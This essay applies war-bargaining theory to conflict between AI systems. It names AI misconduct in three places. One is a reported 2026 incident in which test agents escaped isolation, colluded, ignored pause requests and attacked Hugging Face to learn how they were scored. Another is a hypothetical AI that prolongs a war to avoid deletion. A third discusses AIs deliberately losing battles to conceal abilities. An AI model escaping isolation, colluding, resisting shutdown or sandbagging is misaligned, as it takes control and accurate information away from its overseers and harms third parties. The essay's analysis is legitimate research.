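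Coe's most detailed case is the United States' 2003 invasion of Iraq. After 1991 the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, air patrols and inspections. Coe argues that containment became more expensive as other countries broke the sanctions and ordinary Iraqis grew poorer, while the expected cost of a war fell as Iraq's army decayed. One set of estimates he cites, based on what people knew before the war, puts containment at $300 billion to $700 billion and war at $100 billion to $870 billion. Another puts the war at up to $2 trillion. These ranges overlap too much to show which option was cheaper. Coe takes them as evidence of how widely experts disagreed, and concludes that the beliefs of the people in power mattered most. That may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because the same estimates would also have fitted a decision to continue containment.

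### Arming in a crisis

Arms also change how attractive war is. Slantchev (2004) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a state loses the money it spends on mobilizing whether or not it fights, but the troops raise its chance of winning a war. In his model, state A holds a territory and doesn't know how much state B values it. A raises troops first. B can then stay out or raise its own troops, after which each side can back down or fight.

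Suppose A values the territory at 0.8 and has spent 0.08 on troops. Fighting would cost each side a further 0.1, and each side's chance of victory equals its share of the total spent on troops. If B values the territory at less than about 0.36, it does best to stay out. If B values it at more than about 0.91, it does best to spend 0.56, which leaves A with so little chance of winning that A backs down. Between these values, B does best to spend less than 0.56 and fight. If B values the territory at 0.64, for instance, it spends about 0.15. A still has a 35 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.28 to A. That is more than the 0.1 cost of fighting, so A fights.

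By this point A can infer how much B values the territory from the size of B's army. The two sides therefore fight with full information, although they armed because A lacked it. Slantchev offers this as an answer to a problem with explanations based on private information, which don't easily account for why rivals keep fighting after they have learned about each other.

But neither side in this model can offer to divide the territory. With the same troops in the field, A and B would both be better off with a division that gave A between about 23 and 51 percent than with war. Mobilizing alone therefore doesn't remove the bargaining range, but peace can still take a lot of resources, since A had to spend 0.08 to deter even a B with little desire to attack.

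### Why the sides don't disarm

A and B could avoid both the war and the arms bill by disarming. They would then have 20 to share, and an even split would give each 10 instead of the 9.75 it expects from war. They don't disarm only because neither can trust the other to stay disarmed. So costly peace looks like another of Powell's commitment problems.

Coe largely accepts this. He thinks commitment problems and private information explain why rivals waste resources at all, but not whether they waste them on arms or on fighting. If A and B cared less about the future, the same lack of trust would produce an arms race instead of a war. Predicting war therefore requires comparing the cost of arming with the cost of fighting, as well as identifying the commitment problem.

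The objection also raises the question of why rivals don't make disarmament promises that each can check. Most recent models of arming, including the one in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), assume that states can't perfectly observe each other's arming. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can usually make its arming visible by letting inspectors in. They think the difficulty is that inspectors who can confirm a state is keeping its promise also learn other things, such as where its defenses are weak.

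In Coe and Vaynman's model, B promises not to arm and A rewards it for keeping the promise. Suppose that without a deal, the arms race would leave each side with a payoff of 9.6. B could spend 0.02 a round trying to build a new weapon in secret, with a 5 percent chance of success each time, and the weapon would raise its payoff to 14.6. A can offer B at most the 0.8 that the arms race would waste. By their formula, this deters cheating only if A has at least a 25 percent chance of detecting the work in any round. If the weapon would raise B's payoff to 17.6, A needs at least a 45 percent chance.

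Spies and satellites may provide this. If they don't, B has to open itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspectors do learn something useful, A may prefer to use it to attack or arm. In the example, no deal works if inspection raises A's expected payoff from a conflict by more than about 0.57, the equivalent of an extra three percentage points in its chance of winning the whole stake. The stronger weapon needs closer inspection, but its limit is lower, at about 0.42, or two points.

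Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a broad agreement would have needed because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, and France would not accept limits without them. The powers limited only large warships, which spies could count. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it expected the United States to use what they learned to overthrow its government. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They claim that the conflict between transparency and security was severe at some point in each case, but not that it caused all of that spending.

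This obstacle would disappear if A could bind itself not to use what its inspectors learned. The problem is therefore that A, like B, cannot make a binding promise, and conditional disclosure would supply the kind of promise that is missing.

### How AI could change the costs

An armed peace might cost AIs less than it costs states. A tank has little use in peacetime, but an AI that builds data centers to keep up with a rival can also use them for its own work. If half of what A and B spent on arms was worth buying anyway, their arms race would cost 0.4 instead of 0.8, and they would no longer prefer a decisive war costing 0.5. A race to improve themselves could cost much more. If each had to spend a tenth of the stake in every round to avoid falling behind, arming would cost 4.

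Weapons are also harder to limit when their technology has valuable civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones, so inspectors have to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and distinctive.

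Nuclear arms control can limit either the production of fissile material or its conversion into weapons. Production is easier to inspect, because the plants are large, few and slow, and inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Conversion is quick, easy to hide and possible at many military bases. A limit on large AI training runs resembles a limit on production, because the runs need big sites and a lot of electricity. A ban on using a trained model for attacks resembles a limit on conversion, because the model's owner could copy it to ordinary computers. Rivals may therefore be able to check how much computing power each of them uses long before they can check what it is for.

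Inspecting an AI could also reveal far more than inspecting a factory if the inspectors had to see its whole neural network. Protected hardware of the kind Schlegel and Sun described in 2025 might solve this by reporting only that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. The hardware would have to leak very little information, because in the example above, a leak that improved the rival's odds by three percentage points would ruin the deal.

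The chance that a war would end the arms race may matter most. A cyberattack that disabled all of a rival's data centers might end it within hours and with little loss to the attacker, which would make war attractive even to an AI whose only grievance was the expense of defending itself. An AI with copies running in many places would be much harder to eliminate, so an attack on it would probably leave both sides arming as before. Spreading out copies would therefore make war less tempting, but inspectors would have many more places to check.

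## Fighting as a source of information

Fearon's model treats a war as a single lottery that one side wins outright, but most wars end when both sides agree to stop. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended before either side had won a total victory. The rivals in those 67 wars made a deal that they hadn't made before the fighting. Either they had learned something by fighting, or the war had changed what each could gain by breaking a deal.

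Around 2000, several political scientists began to model states that bargain while they fight. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) describes the early work. Wagner (2000) argued that battles supply information that ordinary bargaining models leave out. In Filson and Werner's (2002) model, a war can begin because the attacker underestimates the defender, who fights to show that it doesn't have to concede so much. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell 2004) treats war as a costly process in which either state may collapse. In an early version of that model, a state that is unsure about its rival makes a better offer each time the rival refuses one.

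### Learning from battles

Suppose A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak and considers the two equally likely. A strong B wins each battle with probability 0.7, and a weak B with probability 0.3. A can update its belief with Bayes' rule by multiplying the starting probability of each type by the chance of the observed result if B is that type, then dividing by the sum of the two products. If B wins the first battle, the products are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so A should now think B is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 70 percent likely to be strong. If B wins again, the probability rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent.

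| B's wins minus A's wins | A's belief that B is strong |
|---|---|
| −2 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 97% |

A win and a loss cancel out as evidence, so A's estimate of B's strength depends only on B's lead. In the earlier example of hidden strength, A offered B 0.1 of the stake unless it thought B was more than 75 percent likely to be strong, in which case it offered 0.7. Under that rule, A would make the low offer when it was one battle behind and the high offer, which even a strong B would accept, when it was two behind. On average, one side gets two battles ahead after about three and a half battles.

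A learns less from each battle when a strong B and a weak B are closer in strength. If a strong B won 55 percent of battles and a weak B 45 percent, A would need about 65 battles on average to become equally sure which one it faced. Slantchev finds that rivals then tend to settle early, because A gains too little from telling the two kinds of B apart to justify the losses from fighting. But where those losses are negligible compared with the stake, as they might be for two AIs competing for a galaxy, even a small difference in strength is worth discovering, and A might fight for a long time to do so.

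Battles give A better evidence of B's strength than B's demands do, because a weak B can demand whatever it likes but can't choose to win. Slantchev therefore calls the battlefield a source of information that the sides cannot manipulate. He also calls it noisy, because a weak army sometimes wins, and no number of battles will make A completely certain of B's strength.

### Learning from refused offers

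A also learns from how B bargains. If only a strong B would refuse a low offer, A would learn more from one refusal than from any number of battles. But a weak B can also refuse, hoping that A will think it is strong and offer more.

Suppose a strong B always refuses and a weak B refuses half the time. A refusal then raises A's belief that B is strong from 50 to 67 percent. If B wins the battle that follows, the belief rises to 82 percent, and if B loses, it falls to 46 percent. If a weak B also always refused, A would learn nothing from the refusal, only from the battle.

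In Slantchev's model, two sides, A and B, take turns making offers, and each refusal leads to a battle over one military objective, such as a fort. A side that captures every objective wins the war. If both sides knew each other's strength, they would settle before the first battle. But A doesn't know whether B is weak, moderately strong or very strong. In the 2003 version, A first makes an offer that only a weak B accepts. A moderately strong B then replies with an offer that A accepts, while a very strong B demands so much that A refuses. A then knows that B is very strong and makes an offer that B accepts, so the war lasts at most two battles.

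Slantchev (2006) corrected the article after a reader pointed out an error in the proof. The proof had overlooked that a moderately strong B would often do better by imitating a very strong one. In his numerical example, A holds six of ten objectives and is unsure only whether B is moderately or very strong. A moderately strong B expects 0.56 of the stake from making a demand that A is sure to refuse, but only 0.26 from making an honest offer. When the sides are patient, every kind of B therefore makes a demand that A is sure to refuse, and A learns nothing from it. A can still learn from the battles and from whether B accepts A's own offers.

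Slantchev says his conclusions survive the correction, including the claim that bargaining reveals more than battles do. The correction weakens that claim, though, because among patient rivals it now rests only on how B responds to A's offers. In his model, a side that rejects an offer must also make a counteroffer, which he admits speeds up learning. Real governments can refuse to talk, and he suggests they often do so during a war because their offers would reveal too much.

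### When the sides stop fighting

Under Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful as a source of information once the two sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome of the war is. They can then settle without agreeing on who would win or knowing everything about each other. Their estimates only need to be close enough that the losses from another battle would outweigh anything it could gain them in negotiations.

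A weak state can gain by fighting a stronger one that overestimates it, because the stronger state will offer generous terms to avoid a long war. This can be true even if the weak state knows it would eventually lose, so war can start without both sides being optimistic. A strong state does worse when its rival doesn't know its strength, because it has to fight to prove it. Slantchev expects powerful states to favor transparency and weaker ones to resist it. Two AIs with different strengths might disagree about inspections for the same reason.

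Patience makes these wars longer, because a side that cares about the future will fight more battles now to get a better settlement later. The wars in the model are still short. With three kinds of B, the corrected version allows at most three battles in the case Slantchev works through. More kinds of B would mean more battles, but each battle and each refused offer would still narrow down which kind B is.

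### Why long wars are hard to explain

Powell objects that this is a poor account of long wars. If the sides fight because they are uncertain, they must stay very uncertain for as long as they fight. He quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years, fighters on both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve, yet many civil wars last much longer. Slantchev had developed the explanation Powell criticizes, but four years later he and Leventoğlu agreed with Powell that it stretches the theory to suppose that enemies need many years of nearly constant contact to learn enough about each other.

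Fearon points out in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that fully rational rivals would learn from each other's offers as well as from battles, so they should settle quickly. This makes it harder to explain long wars between very rational sides by what they learn from fighting. Fearon instead explains long wars by noting that a side may be unable to commit to keeping an offer open. If B shows weakness by accepting A's offer, A might withdraw it and make a worse one, so B may prefer not to bargain at all.

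In reply, defenders of the informational account can cite Fearon and Jin's draft paper *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021). It shows that wars can last quite a long time under reasonable assumptions when the private information is about military capability, even if the sides can make offers frequently. It also finds that the chance of a negotiated settlement falls at first and later rises over the course of a war.

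The other reply is that battles may not reveal the hidden fact. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel 2018) considers a state that doesn't know how much its rival wants to conquer it, and finds that the usual convergence then fails because rivals with different ambitions never fully reveal which kind they are. By Bayes' rule, if an ambitious B and a modest B are equally likely to win each battle, the results don't change A's belief about which one it faces. This could matter a great deal for AIs, whose goals may be harder to observe than their weapons.

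### Fighting until a surprise attack no longer pays

Learning can't end a war that began because neither side could trust the other to keep a deal. Leventoğlu and Slantchev start from Blainey's view that an explanation of why wars begin must also explain why they end. Commitment problems seemed to fail this test. If two states fight because neither can promise not to attack, it is unclear why they could make peace later unless one had been destroyed.

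In one model where both sides have complete information, fighting destroys the resources that made a surprise attack worthwhile. Each side has some resources, and both want the same prize. In each round they can agree on a division, but either can then attack anyway. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse, and a side caught off guard bears the whole risk of collapse.

Suppose the resources and the prize are worth 28 in total, each battle destroys 1, and there is a 20 percent chance in each battle that one side collapses. An equal peace would give each side 14. A side that attacked by surprise would have a 20 percent chance of taking the remaining 27. Otherwise, the two would fight on until one collapsed or both ran out of resources. Under Leventoğlu and Slantchev's formulas, the surprise attack is worth 14.2, so each side would attack and peace would be impossible.

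After three battles, only 25 is left. An equal peace gives each side 12.5, slightly more than the 12.4 a surprise attack is worth. The attacker has less to win, but each further battle would do as much damage as before. The sides can therefore stop fighting, although there is a 49 percent chance that one of them has collapsed by then.

Both sides may also end up worse off than if they had given the prize away. If each side started with 13 and the prize was worth 2, each would finish with 12.5. But giving up the prize would not have secured peace, because the side that did so would have held only 13 and could have expected about 14.2 from a surprise attack.

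The figure of 12.4 assumes that a betrayed side would fight to the end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that this threat isn't credible, since both sides would prefer to make a new deal once they were fighting again. An attacker that expects a quick new deal has less to fear. They find that this makes peace harder to reach and that the sides can end the war only at certain points, so the war lasts longer.

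The same formulas give alarming results for AIs when the stakes are vast and each battle destroys little. Suppose two AIs were competing for the galaxy of 100 billion stars and each lost the equivalent of 10 stars in every battle. Peace would be impossible if a surprise attack had more than about a 1 in 70,000 chance of destroying the rival. Fighting would make peace possible only after most of the galaxy had been destroyed, so the war would almost certainly end with the collapse of one side. A binding promise not to attack would prevent the war.

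### What AIs could learn without fighting

Better inference would shorten the learning process. A human commander may learn little more from a battle than who won, but an AI could get many pieces of evidence from it by analyzing every movement and every failed attack. It could also adjust its offers within seconds.

Simulated battles might replace real ones. Suppose a simulation gives the same winner as a real battle would 90 percent of the time. A strong B would then win 66 percent of simulated battles and a weak B 34 percent. If B won three simulated battles in a row, A would be 88 percent sure that B was strong. It would be less sure after B won two real battles in a row.

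This works only if the errors in different runs are independent. If the simulation overrates B's weapons, it will do so in every run, and a thousand runs will mislead A as badly as one. B could also fake the result by giving a false description of its own forces, so the simulation would need the same kind of secure box as a bet on a simulated war.

A weak B could also fake strength in real battles, to some extent, by using its best weapons first. If it had secretly found a few flaws in A's software, each usable only once, it might win its first two battles as often as a strong B would. If A was certain that a weak B would do this, it would learn nothing from two defeats, and its belief that B is strong would stay at 50 percent instead of rising to 84. To learn more, A would have to keep fighting until B had used up these flaws.

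A strong B can also lose on purpose. It would usually rather look strong to get better terms, but it might want to keep an ability secret until it could use that ability decisively. An AI that expected its rival to study every battle would have more reason to do this than a human army, because each use of a weapon would teach the rival more about how to stop that weapon.

All of these forms of learning take time. If the first cyberattack disabled most of a rival's data centers, there would be no second battle and no new offer. The war would be a single lottery, as in Fearon's model. Slantchev's equilibrium also requires enough military objectives for the sides to fight several battles without either being defeated.

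### How long would AI wars last?

Some writers expect advanced AIs to settle their conflicts because they believe such AIs can prove their strength and make binding promises. If these writers are right, advanced AIs should rarely fight, and any war between them should end within a few battles, in a settlement close to the one they would have made with full information. A long war between AIs that had already inspected each other would be strong evidence against this view, especially if they could also make binding promises.

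Two AIs may also fight because they have locked in incompatible demands, as Clifton and DiGiovanni describe. Each may know exactly how strong the other is, and nothing they learn in battle will allow them to back down. The length of the war instead depends on what they committed to do. If each promised a limited punishment, the war ends when both have carried it out. If each promised to fight until it got its demand, the war ends when one of them collapses. With renegotiation programs, they might replace most of the fighting with a deal, though possibly a poor one for both.

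Goldstein's account of war between AIs and people is compatible with both short and long wars. Since the two have never fought, they should learn a lot from the first few battles. But a government that starts out 99 percent sure that an AI is weak would have to fall seven battles behind before it thought the AI was 75 percent likely to be strong. A government that was completely certain would never change its mind, because a probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule. And if people were fighting because they feared that the AI would soon become stronger than them, an accurate estimate of its strength would give them no reason to stop.

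## When the fighter is not a single decision-maker

So far, A and B have each been a single decision-maker that bears all the gains and losses of its choices, as Fearon assumed. But much of the harm from a real war can fall on people other than the leaders who chose to fight. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent makes decisions for a principal but the two want different things. A single AI pursuing its own goals might fit Fearon's assumption better than any government does, but a government that fights with AI weapons, or an AI that bargains for a company, may fit it worse.

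### What the leader gains and what the country loses

Suppose A and B have even chances in a war that would cost each country 0.1 of the stake. If both leaders counted the whole cost, they could agree on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If soldiers and taxpayers bear A's entire cost, its leader expects 0.5 from war, and the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.6. If the same is true of B, only an even split remains. The range can't shrink any further, because each leader now demands exactly their country's chance of victory, and the two chances add up to 1.

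Rewards that come only from fighting have a stronger effect. War might bring a leader popularity, emergency powers or a place in history, none of which a settlement provides. If each leader bears the full cost of 0.1 but gains the equivalent of 0.15 by going to war, each expects 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.55. Together they demand 1.1, so no division satisfies both. A lottery at the odds of war wouldn't help, since it is worth only 0.5 to each. In general, the range closes when the leaders' combined rewards from fighting exceed the combined costs they bear themselves, so if they bear no costs, any reward is enough.

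Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, study leaders whose share of the gains from war differs from their share of the losses. They define political bias as the leader's share of what the country could win divided by the leader's share of what it could lose, so an unbiased leader has a bias of 1. Two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if they can pay each other and the one who is paid can commit to keeping the peace.

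In one of their examples, two countries, A and B, each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of victory. War destroys 10 of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain from war is therefore 20, and its expected loss is 30. Suppose each leader owns a tenth of their country's wealth, and A's leader also keeps some share of anything A wins or receives. B's leader is unbiased and would pay up to 10 to avoid war.

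| Share of gains A's leader keeps | Bias | What war is worth to A's leader | Least payment that prevents war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −1 | none needed | peace |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 5 | peace, if B pays |
| 30% | 3 | 3 | 10 | peace, if B pays the most it is willing to |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 14 | war |

If both leaders have a bias of 3, each wants to be paid and neither will pay, so they fight.

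In this model, the bargaining range closes because war is a gamble in which A may win 40 or lose 40, and A's leader takes a large share of the winnings but a small share of the losses. The leader keeps the same share of a payment as of a conquest, so no reward comes only from fighting, but a payment has no losses to pass on to others. The biased leader therefore behaves like the risk-seeking agents in the earlier examples, and a lottery can prevent war in both cases. If A and B drew lots for the 40 instead of fighting over it, the draw would be worth 4 to a leader with a bias of 3, and war only 3. Jackson and Morelli don't consider this, because they allow payments in only one direction.

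Bias can also fall after a victory. The leader who owned 10 percent of A's wealth and kept 30 percent of its conquests would then own about 16 percent of a larger country, so the leader's bias would drop from 3 to about 1.9. At even odds, that leader would no longer want to attack another country of the original size.

Payments are riskier when the leader who receives them can't promise to keep the peace, because the money makes that leader's country stronger. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, A's leader has a bias of 4, war destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a tenth of the loser's. B would pay up to 10 to avoid war. If a payment of 10 raised A's chance of victory from 50 to 75 percent, A would take the money and attack. A payment of 8 that hardly changed the odds would keep the peace. A government that paid off a rival in computing power might face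 the same problem, since a little more computing power could make the rival's AI much stronger.

### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

Jackson and Morelli note that a leader who would lose office after a defeat may be more cautious about war than the country is. Once a war is going badly, though, the same fear can prolong it. The political scientist Hein Goemans has argued that some leaders fight on when they expect defeat because they would lose their freedom or their lives after even a moderate one, so a worse defeat can hardly hurt them more.

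Suppose A has a 20 percent chance of winning, and fighting on would cost each side another 0.1 of the stake. Both countries would prefer a peace that gave A between 0.1 and 0.3 of the stake to more fighting. But A's leader will go to prison for accepting less than half. Every settlement B would offer means prison, while fighting on gives the leader a 20 percent chance of avoiding it, so the war continues. B could end it by offering the leader a safe exile, if the leader preferred exile to those odds and trusted B to keep its word.

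An AI could be in the same position if it cared about its own survival and expected its developers to delete it after a defeat. Its rival would then have to offer it some protection as well as a share of the stake, though its own developers might have to promise that protection.

### How AI could separate the decision from the cost

AI weapons could remove much of what deters leaders from war. A leader who attacks with drones and software has fewer deaths to explain to voters and no soldiers who might refuse to fight. That alone wouldn't close the bargaining range, but a much smaller personal reward from war would then be enough to close it.

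Lower costs of war also make a leader more willing to risk fighting a rival of uncertain strength, as in the earlier example of a narrow bargaining range. If AI forces cut both leaders' own costs far enough, A's leader would make the same risky offer, even if the war did as much damage to both countries as before. The effect would be weaker if the fighting reached the leaders' own cities, because AI forces can't spare them that loss.

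Two governments might also let AIs bargain for them. Suppose each trains its AI to get more than half of the stake, with a score of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If each side is equally likely to win a war, war is worth 0.5 to each AI. No division gives both AIs more than half, so at least one always prefers to fight. An even lottery for the whole stake is worth as much to the AIs as war, because their score ignores what war destroys. Both governments would prefer an even split, which is worth 0.5 to them, to war, which is worth 0.4 after the destruction.

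Clifton and his co-authors at the Center on Long-Term Risk call this unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that AIs cause through a series of decisions that none of the people they act for would endorse on reflection. The term doesn't cover a leader knowingly ordering AI forces into an unjustified war. Unendorsed conflict can result from any of the causes on Clifton's list, including incompatible commitments, so it doesn't require a badly chosen score.

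Clifton and his co-authors describe several ways conflict could occur even between AIs that are trying to do what their overseers want. Developers might lock in a design that leaves an AI unable to prove its private information or make binding promises, and discover too late that it needs to. The AIs might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to stop an AI that had misunderstood them. Requiring human approval for major decisions would prevent some of these conflicts, but it wouldn't help if an earlier design choice had already ruled out every good option.

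Clifton and his co-authors also think developers may be able to make conflict less likely even if they fail to give an AI the goals they intended. Rough changes to its training might keep it from becoming spiteful or risk-seeking.

### When no one fully directs a side

A side can also go to war because some of its members act on their own. Baliga and Sjöström give an example from the 1750s, when Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio Valley. According to a historian they cite, both governments wanted to claim the territory without starting a war. People there did things that neither government had foreseen, British and French forces clashed, and neither side found it possible to back down.

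An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can act outside their developer's control in a similar way. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR had only six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from its report.

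This incident is evidence about whether a developer can keep a promise, but not about why negotiations fail, since nobody was bargaining. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI in June to promise not to attack it, OpenAI could have agreed sincerely and the attack might still have happened. A rival deciding whether to trust a deal has to consider this danger as well as deliberate betrayal.

The incident also casts doubt on whether copies of one AI would act as a single decision-maker. One model was responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI found that its agents divided up the work and often adopted one another's goals. But they got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. A rival that reached an agreement with one group of such agents couldn't assume the others would respect it.

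### Choosing a delegate in order to commit

A divided side is sometimes better at making commitments. Schelling pointed out that a party that might back down from a threat can make it believable by handing the decision to someone known to be willing to carry it out, such as a commander who likes fighting.

Jackson and Morelli show that citizens might choose a biased leader because such a leader can get the other country to pay to avoid war. In an example where each country has wealth of 100, two unbiased leaders keep the peace without either country paying. If only A's leader has a bias of 3, B pays 10, so A ends up with 110 and B with 90. If both leaders have a bias of 3, they go to war, which leaves each country with 90 on average. Jackson and Morelli expect one country to choose a biased leader and the other an unbiased one, as in the game of Chicken. But a country facing a leader with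 a bias of 3 ends up with 90 whether it pays or fights, so in this example it loses nothing by choosing a biased leader too.

The result depends on each country knowing what the other has chosen. Baliga and Sjöström quote Schelling's example of two people who bargain by letter. Each signs a firm offer before the other's arrives, and they are then bound to incompatible demands. Two countries that choose their delegates at the same time could make the same mistake.

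A sensible choice of leader can also lead to war when the future is uncertain. Suppose B's leader is unbiased, and A has to choose its leader before it knows whether the winner of a war would take 40 or 60 percent of the loser's wealth. A leader with a bias of 2 settles in both cases, for a payment of 5 at 40 percent and 10 at 60 percent. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 at 40 percent but goes to war at 60 percent. By Jackson and Morelli's formulas, A gains more on average from the more biased leader if the chance of the 40 percent case is above 80 percent. A's citizens would then be taking a calculated risk of war by choosing that leader, as A did when it demanded 0.8 from a B that might be resolute.

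*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time, and also finds that a country able to choose its leader will always choose one biased toward war. War sometimes comes only after a long delay, so the country might enjoy years of favorable deals first.

Developers who train an AI to bargain hard are in effect choosing a delegate. But a delegate makes a threat believable only if the principal can't overrule the delegate. If developers can retrain or switch off their AI, its rival can wait for them to do so. The developers could make the AI's threats believable by giving up control, but then they couldn't stop a conflict they didn't endorse.

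### Dividing control over weapons

Delegation can also make a promise of peace believable. *Self-Containment* (Adam and Sekeris 2010) models two countries, each with one official, the smith, who decides how many weapons to make, and another, the general, who decides whether to attack. Neither country can see the other's weapons, and the general gets only an unreliable report on what the smith has made.

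A simplified version shows how this can prevent a war. Suppose each country holds half of a territory. An armed country takes everything from an unarmed one, two armed countries have even chances, and two unarmed countries can't fight. If the general thinks his own country is armed with probability s and the rival with probability r, he expects 0.5 × (1 + s − r) of the territory from attacking and 0.5 from peace. A ruler who knows that he has an army (s = 1) therefore attacks whenever there is any chance that the rival is unarmed. If r is 0.6, the ruler expects 0.7 from attacking, while a general who thinks there is only an even chance that he has an army expects 0.45 and doesn't attack.

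In Adam and Sekeris's full model, war is certain if each country leaves both decisions to one person. If both countries divide the decisions, either war or peace is possible, and each country sometimes saves the cost of arming. Both prefer this to certain war only if their territories aren't too unequal. A country gains nothing by dividing control if its rival keeps the two decisions together and could gain territory by fighting.

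They tested the idea on 6,490 pairs of countries between 1975 and 2001. They counted a country as centralized if a military officer was its head of state or defense minister. The odds of a militarized dispute in a given year were 80 percent higher if one country in the pair was centralized, and more than twice as high if both were. Fewer than 4 percent of these disputes were full-scale wars, and most involved only a show or limited use of force.

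This is weak support for the model. A civilian dictator who controls both the factories and the army counts as decentralized under this measure, and an officer in government may be more willing to use force, which would be political bias. Adam and Sekeris reasoned that voters would restrain biased officers, so the effect should be smaller between democracies. The difference was not statistically significant, but it narrowly missed the usual 10 percent threshold. They also considered whether countries that expect a war appoint officers to prepare for it. The pattern remained when they used earlier data on who held office, though a country may see a war coming well in advance.

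A developer could try to copy this arrangement by letting one AI system build cyberweapons and another decide whether to use them. A rival would have to believe that the two systems couldn't share what they knew, and OpenAI's agents found ways around that kind of separation. The arrangement also conflicts with inspection, because Adam and Sekeris's general holds back when he is unsure of his own strength, but an AI that can prove its strength to a rival must be able to measure it.

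## More than two AI agents

Every case so far has had two sides, however many people or AI systems made up each one. Many wars have more. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2014) calculate that 40 percent of wars with more than 1,000 casualties between 1823 and 2003 involved more than two countries. If several developers build powerful AIs at about the same time, disputes among those AIs may have several sides, and Fearon's result does not extend straightforwardly to such disputes.

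### Three equal agents

War can also occur when every possible agreement has some coalition that can block it. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) adds this cause to Fearon's list and gives the example of three equally strong countries, any two of which can easily defeat the third.

Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, are dividing a stake worth 1. Any two are certain to defeat the third, and a war destroys a fraction c of the stake, so the winners have 1 − c to divide. Let xA, xB and xC be the agents' shares in any division.

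A and B can both gain by attacking C whenever 1 − c is more than xA + xB, the total they already hold. The division is therefore safe from this pair only if xA + xB ≥ 1 − c. Safety from the other two pairs likewise requires xA + xC ≥ 1 − c and xB + xC ≥ 1 − c. Each agent's share appears in two of these conditions, so adding all three gives 2(xA + xB + xC) ≥ 3(1 − c). The shares add up to 1, so 2 ≥ 3 − 3c, which means that c must be at least 1/3. If it is, an equal division is safe, because each pair already holds two-thirds, which is at least 1 − c.

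Any loss from war is enough to create a bargaining range between two agents, but with three agents, war has to destroy at least a third of everything for one to exist.

If c is 0.1, A and B can abandon an equal division, attack C and get 0.45 each. C can outbid B by offering A half the stake for peace and keeping the other half. B would then have nothing, so it could offer C 0.52 to join an attack on A and keep 0.38 for itself. Under any deal, some pair can do better by making a different one, which game theorists call an empty core.

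A lottery doesn't help agents with linear utility, because their average shares would have to meet the same three conditions. Risk aversion doesn't help either, because the attackers are certain to win.

More agents can make the problem better or worse. If any majority of equal agents is certain to win a war, an equal division is safe only if war would destroy at least the share held by the agents outside the smallest majority. If war would destroy less than that, no division is safe.

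| Equal agents | Smallest majority | Least that war must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 7 | 4 | 43% |

*Multiple Threats to Peace* (Ray, 2010) proves a more general result for a society whose members have complete information and can commit to any payments. Groups can form along lines of class, region or religion. For each possible fight, some set of payments would leave both sides better off than fighting, but there may be no single set that prevents every fight.

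Small groups cause the trouble in his model, because a small group that wins has fewer members to share the prize, so each of them fights harder. Suppose the effort of fighting is the only cost of war and rises with the square of the effort. By Ray's formulas, a group with a tenth of the population then wins a quarter of the time, and after its costs it expects about 16 percent of the prize. Seven such groups would together want more than the whole. (Ray says six are enough, but by his own formula six would want only 94 percent.)

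Small groups lose this advantage if every member of the winning group enjoys the prize in full, as with an official religion. A peaceful arrangement then exists if the people outside each group can also act as a group and the losers will accept money as compensation.

An empty core doesn't prove that war will follow. The agents might keep renegotiating without fighting, or the first pair to make a threat might get what it wants. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) models three players with full information and a single round of bargaining. In this model, the players always avoid war and a stable state always exists, but the threat of war determines who allies with whom. Stronger allies make an alliance more threatening, but they also demand more of its gains. Whether three agents fight therefore depends on how they bargain as well as on what each pair could win.

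### A third party as a cause of war

Agents may also fight because they care about the same policy. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) models three states that have full information and can enforce any agreement they reach. Each either accepts a proposed policy or attacks one of the others, and a state left out of the fighting can join. The winner sets the policy for everyone.

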